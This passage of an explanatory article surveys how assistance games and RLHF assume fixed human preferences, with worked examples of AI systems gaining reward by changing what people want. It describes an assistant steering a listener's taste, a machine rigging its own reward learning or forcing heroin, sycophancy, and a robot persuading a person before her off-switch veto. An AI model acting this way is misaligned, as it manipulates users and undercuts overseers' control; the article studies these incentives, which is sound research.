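# Human preferences that AI systems can change: a gap in assistance games and in learning from human feedback

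## How do AI systems learn what people want?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act on what people want. Nobody can list everything people want, so developers have systems learn it, either from what people do or from how people judge a system's output. Two prominent approaches are assistance games, in which a machine works towards a goal that only the human knows, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards outputs that people choose as better. Both usually treat a person's preferences, meaning how the person ranks outcomes, as fixed. But preferences change, and an AI system can be one of the causes.

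*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily. She tells it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard what she said and help her order fast food. The assistant can respect the earlier wish or the present one, but not both. Learning more about what Alice said would not help, because she stated both wishes clearly.

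### Rewards, policies and horizons

Researchers usually describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward function, which gives a number to each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

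*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the parts of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 for each step at which the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, such as "heater on below 70°F, otherwise off". The thermostat begins by switching the heater more or less at random and, over many trials, shifts towards the choices that brought more reward.

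The horizon is the number of future steps that the objective takes into account. Suppose a cold room needs an hour to warm up. A thermostat with a horizon of several hours would get more reward by starting the heater, but one with a horizon of one minute would not, because the reward for a warm room would come too late to count.

The thermostat's reward function is based on someone who wants the room at 70°F. If that person gets used to 66°F, the MDP doesn't change, and the thermostat still gets rewarded for 70°F.

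### A machine that is uncertain about the goal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this way of building machines the standard model of AI: people define the objective and the machine does the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that the standard model suits artificial settings such as a chessboard and breaks down in the real world, where people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine with a fixed objective can also be expected to defend itself against interference, including interference from people who have noticed that the objective is wrong. Russell proposes three principles for a different kind of machine:

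1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell points out that uncertainty about the objective makes a difference when a machine can get more evidence while it is acting. It can then be worth the delay to ask a question or to let a person switch the machine off. A machine that could never learn anything more would average over the possible objectives and pursue the average as if it were a fixed goal.

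*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already given the idea a mathematical form, now better known as the assistance game. In one of its examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human knows how much paperclips and staples are worth to her, but the robot does not. She first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Both receive the same reward, which is the value of the items to the human. Suppose she makes two staples. If she would do so only when she values a staple at more than twice as much as a paperclip, the robot can infer that she does, and its best choice is to make 90 staples.

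The human also has a reason to act differently from how she would act alone. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. Alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. So she makes one of each, giving up 0.02 to teach the robot that she wants both.

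### Training on human judgements

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people only have to judge a system's behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to tasks where people recognise good behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it or write a reward function for it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train the robot to do a backflip.

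*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI later trained the language model InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. The researchers trained GPT-3, which until then had only learned to continue text, to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs to compare. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

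The next step turns the comparisons into a reward model, a learned predictor of human judgements that stands in for the people during training. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the score r. To fit the scores to the choices, researchers need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two answers A and B it gives the probability that a person chooses A:

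P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress that comparisons reveal only the differences between scores, not their absolute level. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

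Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the answer the person chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the scores until the total penalty over tens of thousands of comparisons is small.

Finally, the language model itself goes through reinforcement learning. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to run freely, this process tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. What training maximises, on average over answers, is

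score − β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the new model gives ten times as often as the original did loses 2.3β. Liu and colleagues also give the formula for the best policy under this objective, which shows how much depends on β. Take two answers that were equally likely in the original model and whose scores differ by one point. With β at 1, the better one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with β at 0.1 about 22,000 times. The penalty keeps the model close to its earlier habits. It does not measure what an answer does to the person who reads it.

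In this standard form of RLHF, each episode is one prompt and one answer, so the horizon is a single step. Lambert notes that developers can also model whole conversations. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training. Other parts use judgements from AI models instead of humans, or rewards that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Liu and colleagues regard checkable rewards as a complement to RLHF, because no program can verify whether an answer has the right tone or helps a particular person.

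### One reward function throughout

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of the assistance game in which the human's only move is to state a preference. The basic versions of both approaches assume that one unchanging reward function describes the person throughout, which Carroll and colleagues call the static-preference assumption.

An assistance game assumes by definition that what the person wants does not change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish the state of the world, which changes from step to step, from the "static reward parameters", which are drawn at random once, at the start. Later work has made the games much larger but kept this assumption. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, but each episode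 has a single goal from start to finish. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also makes the goal part of the game's starting conditions, and only the human observes it.

RLHF also assumes that preferences are stable, but the assumption is easier to miss because it enters when the scores are fitted. The Bradley-Terry model treats inconsistency in people's choices as random. If a rater prefers blunt answers in March and gentle ones in June, and makes equally many comparisons in each month, the best fit gives both styles the same score, which doesn't describe the rater in either month. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) list the stability of preferences among the unstated assumptions of RLHF practitioners. They also ask whether labelling many examples in a row might itself shift a rater's preferences, but they do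 not measure this.

Assuming that preferences stay fixed does little harm in short tasks. Someone who spends a few minutes building a Minecraft house will probably want the same house at the end. Developers can also catch up with changed preferences by collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues describe. But each new reward model captures preferences at only one time and contains no record of whether the previous system helped change them. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls the plasticity of human preferences an open problem, because it is unclear how to decide for a person whose preferences change and because a system might gain from making preferences easier to satisfy.

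### Feedback, beliefs, behaviour and preferences

When people say that an AI system changed what somebody wants, they may have any of several different effects in mind.

A system can change the feedback it receives without changing the beliefs or preferences of the person who gives it. Suppose an answer opens by praising the contractor's question, and the contractor rates it higher than an equally good answer without the praise. The praise has raised the rating used in training, but it has not changed the contractor's view of the facts or idea of a good answer.

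A system can also change people's beliefs. If the assistant tells Alice that a certain burger has half the calories she thought, she may order it even though she cares about her health as much as before. False beliefs can lead to positive feedback because, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, raters can be fooled into approving actions that do not help them.

Behaviour can change while the goal stays the same, as it did in the Minecraft experiments. A simulated player working alone placed or broke about 200 blocks per house. With the trained assistant, the player placed or broke 158, and the assistant built about 27% of the house. The player's actions changed because the assistant did part of the building, but by design the player's goal was still the same house.

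Carroll and colleagues continue the story of Alice to illustrate a change in preferences. Training rewarded her assistant for her future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant supports her unhealthy eating, and Alice ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the original request might be horrified.

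Even this example is ambiguous. Soothing might change Alice's beliefs by convincing her that fast food is harmless, or she might know all the risks and have come to care less about them. A rough test is to give her accurate information and see whether she returns to her earlier choice. Carroll and colleagues do not need to decide between these explanations, because their model, which lets the reward function change over time, combines preferences, beliefs and emotions in one "cognitive state". This is mathematically convenient, but a result about influence in their model is not necessarily a result about preferences in the narrow sense.

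The same caution applies to data from real products. Russell argues that algorithms which choose social media posts to maximise clicks will learn to make people's clicking more predictable. But clicking is behaviour, and it may become more predictable because of a new taste, a new belief or mere habit. A record of clicks does not show which of these caused the change.

### Matching an opinion and changing it

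A chatbot that agrees with its user may be matching the user's opinion or influencing it. Suppose a user already thinks that the city should ban cars from the centre, and is pleased when the chatbot calls this a good idea and rates the answer highly. If the user would have held the same opinion anyway, the chatbot has only matched it. The answer can still be objectionable. If the chatbot would have praised the opposite plan just as warmly to somebody else, this is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

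Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system has influenced someone by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This can give a different answer from comparing the person's views before and after. A chatbot has not influenced a user who stops supporting the car ban over a year if the user would have done so anyway. But it may have greatly influenced a user whose opinion stayed the same, if its steady agreement prevented a change of mind.

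Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system, so researchers have to estimate the case they did not observe, for instance from a comparable group of people who did not use the system. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it can be hard even to say what "doing nothing" would mean.

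## Does an assistant's uncertainty stop it from changing preferences?

In an assistance game, a machine has nothing to gain from changing what a person wants, because the game assumes that preferences are fixed. The machine's uncertainty about those preferences has little to do with it. If preferences can change, even a very uncertain machine may gain by steering the person towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

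### The rules of an assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an assistance game by its parts:

- S: the possible states of the world.
- A_H and A_R: the actions available to the human and to the robot.
- T: the rule for how likely each next state is, given the present state and both actions.
- Θ: the possible reward parameters. Each parameter, written θ, stands for one complete set of preferences.
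- R: the reward function, which gives a number for each combination of a state, a pair of actions and a value of θ.
- P₀: the probabilities of the possible starting points, each of which combines a state with a value of θ.
- γ: a discount factor between 0 and 1. If it is below 1, later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a random draw from P₀ that sets the initial state and θ. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). A draw from T then sets the next state. T changes only the state, and no other rule changes θ, so θ keeps its initial value throughout the game.

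The robot's estimate of θ does change. In the office-supplies example, θ is the value of a paperclip, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At first the robot considers all values equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples exactly when θ is below 1/3. When the robot sees her do this, it can conclude that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. If it will learn nothing more, its best choice is to act as if θ were exactly 1/6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies that depends only on the present state and the robot's probabilities for θ, so the robot never has to remember more than those probabilities.

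### What the fixed parameter secures

No action in the game alters θ, so the robot cannot get more reward by making the human easier to satisfy. It also cannot gain by biasing its own estimate. Suppose a robot has to paint a kitchen and assigns a 50% probability each to the owner wanting white and wanting blue. It asks a leading question, "White would be nicer, wouldn't it?" Owners who want white always say yes, and 60% of those who want blue also say yes, out of politeness. A robot that accounts for this will be 62.5% sure of white after a yes and certain of blue after a no. It expects a yes 80% of the time, so its average probability for white after the answer is 0.8 × 62.5% + 0.2 × 0% = 50%, the same as before the question.

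This property of rational updating is called conservation of expected evidence. The robot can't expect any way of asking to push its estimate in a chosen direction, but some ways are less informative than others. It would paint the kitchen the right colour 70% of the time if it asked the leading question, and every time if it asked a neutral question that owners answered truthfully.

In slides for a conference talk, Russell (2017) applies similar reasoning to wireheading, in which a machine takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward. If the reward signal is only information about what a person wants, a machine that takes control of the signal loses that information and gains nothing.

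Uncertainty can also make a robot defer to people. Rohin Shah, who worked on assistance games at Berkeley, describes this result, known as the off-switch game, in a newsletter about Russell's ideas. A robot is considering an action and can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the person. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and so is switching off. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because she will allow the action if it is worth 10 and switch the robot off otherwise.

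But her veto protects only the preferences she has when she uses it. If the robot could first persuade her to like the action, the action would always be worth 10 to her, and she would always allow it. Persuading her and then waiting would be worth 10 instead of 5. The off-switch game leaves out this possibility because the action's value is fixed before the robot does anything.

### A listener whose taste changes

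Suppose an assistant chooses music for a listener who likes either jazz or classical. If its designers keep θ fixed, the assistant will misread any change in her taste. Say it assumes that she picks her favourite 80% of the time. Each jazz choice then multiplies the odds that she prefers jazz by four, so ten choices take the odds from even to more than a million to one. If her taste then changes and she starts to pick classical, the assistant can only treat these choices as mistakes, and she has to make ten in a row before the odds are even again. If the assistant's own playlists caused the change, its model doesn't record that.

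An assistant this certain also has little reason to defer. Shah summarises a paper by Ryan Carey showing that a robot with a wrong belief about the reward may no longer obey an instruction to shut down. According to Shah, Russell's answer is that a machine should never rule out any hypothesis completely, and should add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain a person's behaviour badly.

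A more complicated hypothesis can describe some changes in preference with a single fixed parameter. For example, θ could stand for "jazz until June and classical afterwards". But if the listener's taste follows what the assistant plays, θ has to stand for something like "whatever she has heard most". An assistant that becomes confident of this does not need to find out what she likes today, because it can play whatever is easiest to supply until she likes it.

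The designers might instead let θ change from step to step, and count each day's reward by the listener's taste on that day. Suppose the assistant has a better library of jazz than of classical, so a day of jazz is worth 10 to someone who prefers jazz, and a day of classical is worth 6 to someone who prefers classical. Music of the other kind is worth 0, but a classical listener comes to prefer jazz after five days of hearing it. Over 30 days, playing classical to a classical listener earns 30 × 6 = 180. Playing her only jazz earns nothing for the first five days and then 25 × 10 = 250, so the assistant earns more by changing her taste.

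Uncertainty doesn't help in this case. If the assistant thinks both tastes are equally likely, playing jazz throughout earns an average of 275, while asking her and respecting the answer earns 240. The assistant would play jazz whatever she said, so it has no reason to ask.

### Cake, death and heroin

Shah and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, debated in May 2020 whether assistance games are open to this sort of manipulation. Armstrong began with a post, *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* A prior is the set of probabilities a machine starts with, and Armstrong thought it mattered much less than the rule for updating it. Behaviour reveals preferences only if one assumes how the two are connected. If a woman keeps going back to a restaurant and ordering the Sichuan hot pot, she probably likes it. But if she owes money to the mobster who owns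 the restaurant, her orders are weak evidence of her taste.

In the original assistance game, the human is assumed to know her true reward function and act on it, perhaps with random errors. Armstrong thinks this is false of real people, and argues that a machine that relied on this assumption could end up drugging someone with heroin. People who have been given heroin ask for more, and the machine would take this as evidence that they like it.

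Shah replied by distinguishing two ways to build such a machine. In the first, an estimator infers what the person wants, and a separate actor with a better understanding of the world tries to get a high score from the estimator. Shah agreed that this actor would manipulate the estimator. It would give the person heroin so that she asked for more and the estimator inferred that she loves it. The second is an assistance game, in which one system does both the estimating and the acting. This system might still try heroin on someone, misread the result and carry on, but it would not set out to mislead itself.

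A comment by Shah on another post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, shows with numbers what is wrong with the two-part machine. The machine can ask a person whether she wants to try heroin, or it can simply give it to her. It adopts a different reward function in each case:

| What the machine does | Reward it then assigns to giving heroin | Reward it then assigns to asking |
|---|---|---|
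| Gives heroin | 5 | 7 |
| Asks, and hears "no" | −1 | 1 |

Asking is better by 2 under either reward function, but the machine gives her heroin because it compares the 5 it would get for doing so with the 1 it would get for asking. It can predict with certainty what each action will lead it to conclude, and a rational learner that could do this would already believe the conclusion.

Armstrong answered with *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. In one of its examples, a machine is waiting for a human to confirm whether people want cake or death. It finds death easier to produce, so it tries to trick, force or bribe the human into saying "death". Armstrong calls this rigging the learning process. But a machine would do exactly the same if it were not learning at all and simply maximised one fixed reward function:

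R₁ = I_cake × R_cake + I_death × R_death

Here I_cake is 1 if the human says "cake" and 0 otherwise, and I_death works the same way for "death". R_cake and R_death are the rewards for producing cake and death. So a machine with a fixed objective can still gain by changing what people say.

Armstrong argues that some reasonable preferences have the same form as R₁, even though R₁ looks contrived and a designer might want to exclude everything like it. A patient may want an operation only if she consents to it, and a machine that believed the operation would help her would then try to get her consent. The single preference not to be hungry can also be written as two preferences with a switch between them, one for food when hungry and one for no food when full. A ban on every reward function that can be written with a switch would therefore also exclude ordinary wishes.

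In the heroin case, people refuse heroin if somebody asks them first, but want more of it once they have had it, and the machine has to explain both facts with one fixed reward function. One function that fits rewards withholding heroin from people the machine has asked and supplying it to people who were forced to take it. A machine that believed this might decide to force heroin on everyone, without any part of it deceiving another part.

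Shah conceded much of this. He had claimed something narrower than Armstrong thought, that the best policy for an assistance game does not rig the learning process as judged by that game's prior. If the prior and the updating rule are bad, the machine may behave badly for other reasons. Armstrong had also pointed out that people acquire new preferences, and that a machine might help them do so in ways few would object to, such as by gently persuading someone to try strawberries. Shah called this "a challenge that assistance games don't even come close to addressing".

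The two agree about what happens inside the game. Their exchange leaves open whether anyone can write a rule connecting behaviour to preferences that makes the heroin-forcing reward function very improbable. Armstrong doubts that designers can do so without first working out what human preferences are, which is the problem the machine was supposed to solve. Neither tested a real system, so we cannot learn from the exchange how often a machine would adopt such a reward function in practice.

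### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

In his last comment in the exchange, Armstrong said that some procedures look like ordinary learning but can still be rigged. For example, a machine could start at 50% for cake and 50% for death, then believe whatever the programmer says. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) gave two precise conditions for telling good procedures from bad ones when a machine learns its reward function while already acting on it.

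Learning is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the machine cannot change. The machine's probabilities for different reward functions are then just a consequence of its probabilities for different environments:

P(R | h) = sum over all environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here h is the history of the machine's actions and observations, and P(R | h) is the probability it gives to the reward function R after that history. Learning is unriggable if the reward function the machine ends up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. This is conservation of expected evidence again, applied to reward functions.

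The paper illustrates both conditions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. A banker's career is worth 10 to a child who has settled on banking, and a doctor's career is worth 1 to a child who has settled on medicine. The kind of learning depends on what the child already knows about the parents:

| What the child knows | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of learning |
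|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child discovers a fact by asking either one. If they answer independently, the child cannot expect a better result from one parent than from the other, but the choice of which parent to ask decides the career when they disagree. If the child knows both answers in advance, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

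A riggable learner can choose an action that is worse than an alternative under every one of its possible goals. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point. The child still asks her and scores 10 − 1 = 9, because asking the father would score only 1. Yet with the goal fixed as either banker or doctor, asking the father scores 1 point more. This is the same mistake as in Shah's heroin table. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process will produce such choices under some relabelling of its reward functions, and that unriggable processes never do.

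A machine can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a chess-playing machine plays white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the machine can swap the two rewards without changing which side it will play. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the machine makes the swap because it would then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

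Any uninfluenceable learning process is also unriggable. The converse holds only in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, but they may need a larger set of possible environments and different reward functions.

They also trained simulated agents on the career example. The agent moves around a grid of four by three squares, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step costs 0.1. In one version, both parents will say "doctor", and the agent can learn this over many rounds of training. An agent that did the right thing fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9. The riggable agent avoided both parents to keep its 50% chance of being a banker, and took the money. It earned 4.9 by its own estimate, but −0.1 by the reward function that either parent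 would have given it. In another version, the mother would say "banker", and the riggable agent went to ask her before collecting the money. It earned 9.5, compared with 9.9 for an agent that went straight to the money.

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose people tell a machine to maximise whatever reward function they will write down and put in an envelope in an hour's time. The machine can then write its own note. If they tell it to maximise what they *would have* written had they never switched it on, it can still swap the notes, but it gains nothing by doing so, because a forged note is no evidence of what people would have written. However, somebody has to define what would have happened without the machine, and people would be unable to use what they learned with its help to change its goal. Armstrong and colleagues say that any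 learning process which people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a considerable drawback, because ordinary users expect to be able to correct their assistants.

In an assistance game, θ is drawn before the machine acts, so learning about θ is uninfluenceable. This prevents the machine from changing its objective, but not necessarily from changing the person's preferences. Suppose Alice wanted her assistant to help her eat healthily, but θ records only that she should enjoy her meals. The assistant cannot change that objective, but it can achieve it by getting her to like whatever is easiest to cook. To rule this out, θ would also have to record what Alice thinks about having her tastes changed.

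### Aiming at the preferences themselves

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, argues that click-maximising social media algorithms gain by changing users' preferences, not just their clicking habits. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary by a newcomer to the field, objects that a machine meant to satisfy preferences might have a similar incentive. According to the summary, Russell's reply is that the machine should optimise "the reward itself", meaning human preferences, rather than a proxy for them. The newcomer was not convinced, arguing that every decision-maker has to rely on proxies.

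Russell's reply works when a machine can tamper with the evidence of what people want, such as clicks and ratings. A machine that aims at the preferences behind that evidence gains nothing by forging it, as Russell had already argued about wireheading. But the music assistant changes the preferences themselves. After five days the listener really does prefer jazz, and she enjoys the following 25 days more than she would have enjoyed classical. An assistant that aimed at her actual preferences on each day, rather than a proxy for them, would still earn 250 by changing her taste and 180 by respecting it.

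To avoid this, the designers would have to specify which preferences count: those she had at the start, those she has later, or those she would have had without the assistant. The phrase "the reward itself" does not specify which. Learning more about her does not settle the question either, because the assistant in the example could know her taste on every day and still face the same choice.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which he wrote after the book, Russell still lists the plasticity of preferences as an open problem. He refers to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* on how to decide for someone whose preferences change. He does not suggest in the essay that uncertainty about θ removes a machine's incentive to make people easier to satisfy.

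Others read *Human Compatible* the same way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises the preference-based approach, cites the book as an example of the approach's supporters acknowledging that preference change is a challenge. Shah's summary also lists changing preferences among the difficulties, and mentions one possible solution, which is for a machine to learn people's meta-preferences, including their views about how their preferences may change. But meta-preferences could also change, and in an assistance game they would have to be part of θ, which the machine has to learn from behaviour.

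### Less perfect humans and larger games

Researchers have relaxed several of the other assumptions in the original game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that solves the games with exponentially less computation and also works when the human is not perfectly rational. In the larger games this method made solvable, the human still chose actions that taught the robot what she wanted, and the robot interpreted them as teaching.

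In 2019, Chan and colleagues dropped the assumption that people know what they want, in a model called the assistive multi-armed bandit. In a bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. In the assistive version, the human learns how much she likes each option by trying it, while the robot sees only what she chooses. Russell's essay cites this work as an extension to humans who don't know their own preferences.

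This makes the model more realistic, and it would stop a machine from treating every early choice as a considered one. Somebody who orders a different dish on each of her first five visits to a restaurant may just be exploring the menu. But only her beliefs about the options change in the model, while the payoffs stay the same. If she tries oysters three times and decides that she likes them, the model treats this as the discovery of a taste she had all along, because it cannot represent a taste that eating oysters created.

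AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, shows that a huge number of possible goals is less of an obstacle than it used to be. But if the human's goal cannot change within an episode, as in Minecraft, an assistant has no reason to guard against changing it, however many goals the assistant considers.

### Preferences that change from round to round

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of T rounds in which the human's preferences can change during play. In each round, the human has one of N possible preferences, and only she knows which. She takes an action, the assistant sees it and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Her preference may be different in every round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the first round.

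The human and the assistant both have to learn how to work together. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure their success by regret:

regret = reward of the best fixed pair of policies − reward actually earned

A fixed pair is one rule for how the human should signal each preference and one for how the assistant should respond to each signal. The best fixed pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have done best over the whole sequence of preferences. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round relative to this pair shrinks towards zero.

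Finding the best pair can take an impractical amount of computation, so the main results use a lower standard, 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward. The paper gives efficient learning methods whose shortfall from this standard grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the human and the assistant agree on a code before they start, the shortfall grows roughly as the square root of T. No efficient method can guarantee more than this standard in every game unless the complexity classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

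The guarantees fail if later preferences can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues call whatever chooses the preferences "nature". They prove that if nature can respond to play, there are games in which any learning method has an expected regret of at least

(N − 2) / (2N) × T

With three preferences, this is T/6, so over 6,000 rounds the human and the assistant lose at least 1,000 points compared with the best fixed pair.

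The proof uses a simple game. Suppose the human wants tea, coffee or water and can press a red or a green button. The assistant sees which button was pressed and brings a drink, and both get 1 point if it is the one the human wanted. With only two buttons, no code can give each of the three drinks its own signal.

In hindsight, a fixed code could have worked in at least two-thirds of the rounds. One of the drinks must have come up in no more than a third of them, so the human and the assistant could have ignored that drink and used one button for each of the others.

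During play, nature can keep them from getting the drink right more than half the time. It knows the history and how each of them learns, so it can work out how likely the human is to press each button for each drink, and how likely the assistant is to bring each drink in response. Suppose they would get tea right more than half the time. Then the assistant must respond to at least one button with tea more than half the time. If they would also get coffee right more than half the time, the assistant must respond to the other button with coffee more than half the time, since it cannot bring both drinks that often in response to the same button. Whichever button the human presses for water, the assistant will then bring water less than half the time, so nature makes her want water. In every round there is at least one drink that they get right no more than half the time, and nature can always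 choose it. The loss per round is therefore at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

The argument depends on the human and the assistant making their random choices independently. If they shared a die roll hidden from nature, they could use it to choose a new pair of drinks to cover in each round, and would be right two-thirds of the time whatever the human wanted.

With three preferences, the pair can still meet the lower standard, because 63% of two-thirds is only about 42%. With five preferences and four buttons, the best fixed code is right at least 80% of the time, and 63% of that is slightly more than half. So with five or more preferences and one fewer button than preferences, the pair can't meet even the lower standard.

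This result shows that a guarantee for preferences that change independently of the assistant need not carry over to preferences that respond to it. It is not a result about AI systems that change what people want, because in its setting nature is an adversary that picks preferences to make the assistant fail, and the assistant has no goal of bringing about one preference rather than another. Real people's preferences respond to an assistant in less hostile ways, and may even become easier to predict.

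Regret would also be a poor measure of manipulation, because it compares the assistant with the best fixed pair on the preferences that actually occurred. Suppose an assistant gradually turned a coffee drinker into someone who always wants tea, then brought her tea every day. The best fixed pair would earn almost no more than the assistant on the same sequence of preferences, so the assistant's regret would be close to zero.

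## When does changing preferences earn more reward?

The music assistant earned more reward by turning a classical listener into a jazz listener because its designers measured each day's reward by her taste that day, and because 30 days was long enough to make up for five days of music she disliked. Carroll and colleagues built a general model of such cases, in which they can vary which of a person's evaluations count and how far into the future the system's objective extends.

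### A model in which the person can change

In their model, the dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), the reward function can change, partly because of what the system does. A DR-MDP has five parts:

- S: the possible states of the world outside the person.
- Θ: the possible cognitive states of the person. Each is written θ and, unlike the θ of an assistance game, includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences.
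- A: the actions available to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a): the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, given the present s and θ and the system's action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′): a family of reward functions, one for each θ. Each of them gives a number to every possible step.

Unlike the transition rule of an assistance game, T changes the person as well as the world.

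Each reward function can also score steps at which the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober person may want her friends to take away her car keys whenever she is drunk, even though she would object at the time. Taking her keys while she is drunk gets a high score from her sober reward function and a low score from her drunk one.

Carroll and colleagues take R_θ to be whatever the best available reward-learning method would output for a person in cognitive state θ. They doubt that someone who turns down breakfast because she has just eaten should count as having a new reward function, but current methods often cannot separate such effects from preferences.

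A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. In that case, the designers have to choose which versions of the person's preferences count.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

To make their comparison with doing nothing exact, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system always has that option. The inaction policy takes it at every step. They then give three definitions:

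- The natural reward evolution is the set of probabilities for the different sequences of cognitive states (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on) under the inaction policy.
- A policy influences the reward if it leads to different probabilities for those sequences.
- An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the reward.

The definition of influence sets no minimum size for the effect. If 30% of an app's users would lose interest in football over a year without the app, and 31% lose interest with it, the app has influenced them. The definition also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so a tutor that gets pupils to enjoy mathematics influences them too.

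The definition of an incentive requires *every* optimal policy to influence the person. If one optimal policy leaves the natural evolution of the person's preferences unchanged, there is no incentive, although the system might still adopt an optimal policy that does influence them.

Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, an objective can create an influence incentive even when changing people's tastes earns the system no reward. For example, if a system is rewarded only for being unpredictable, its best policy is to act at random. If its random recommendations change people's tastes, the objective creates an influence incentive. Other researchers use a narrower definition, under which influence has to be a means of getting more reward. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader one because accidental influence can be harmful too.

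### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The central example is Bob, who at first dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was at first or returns him to that state. His two reward functions are:

| Who evaluates the step | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
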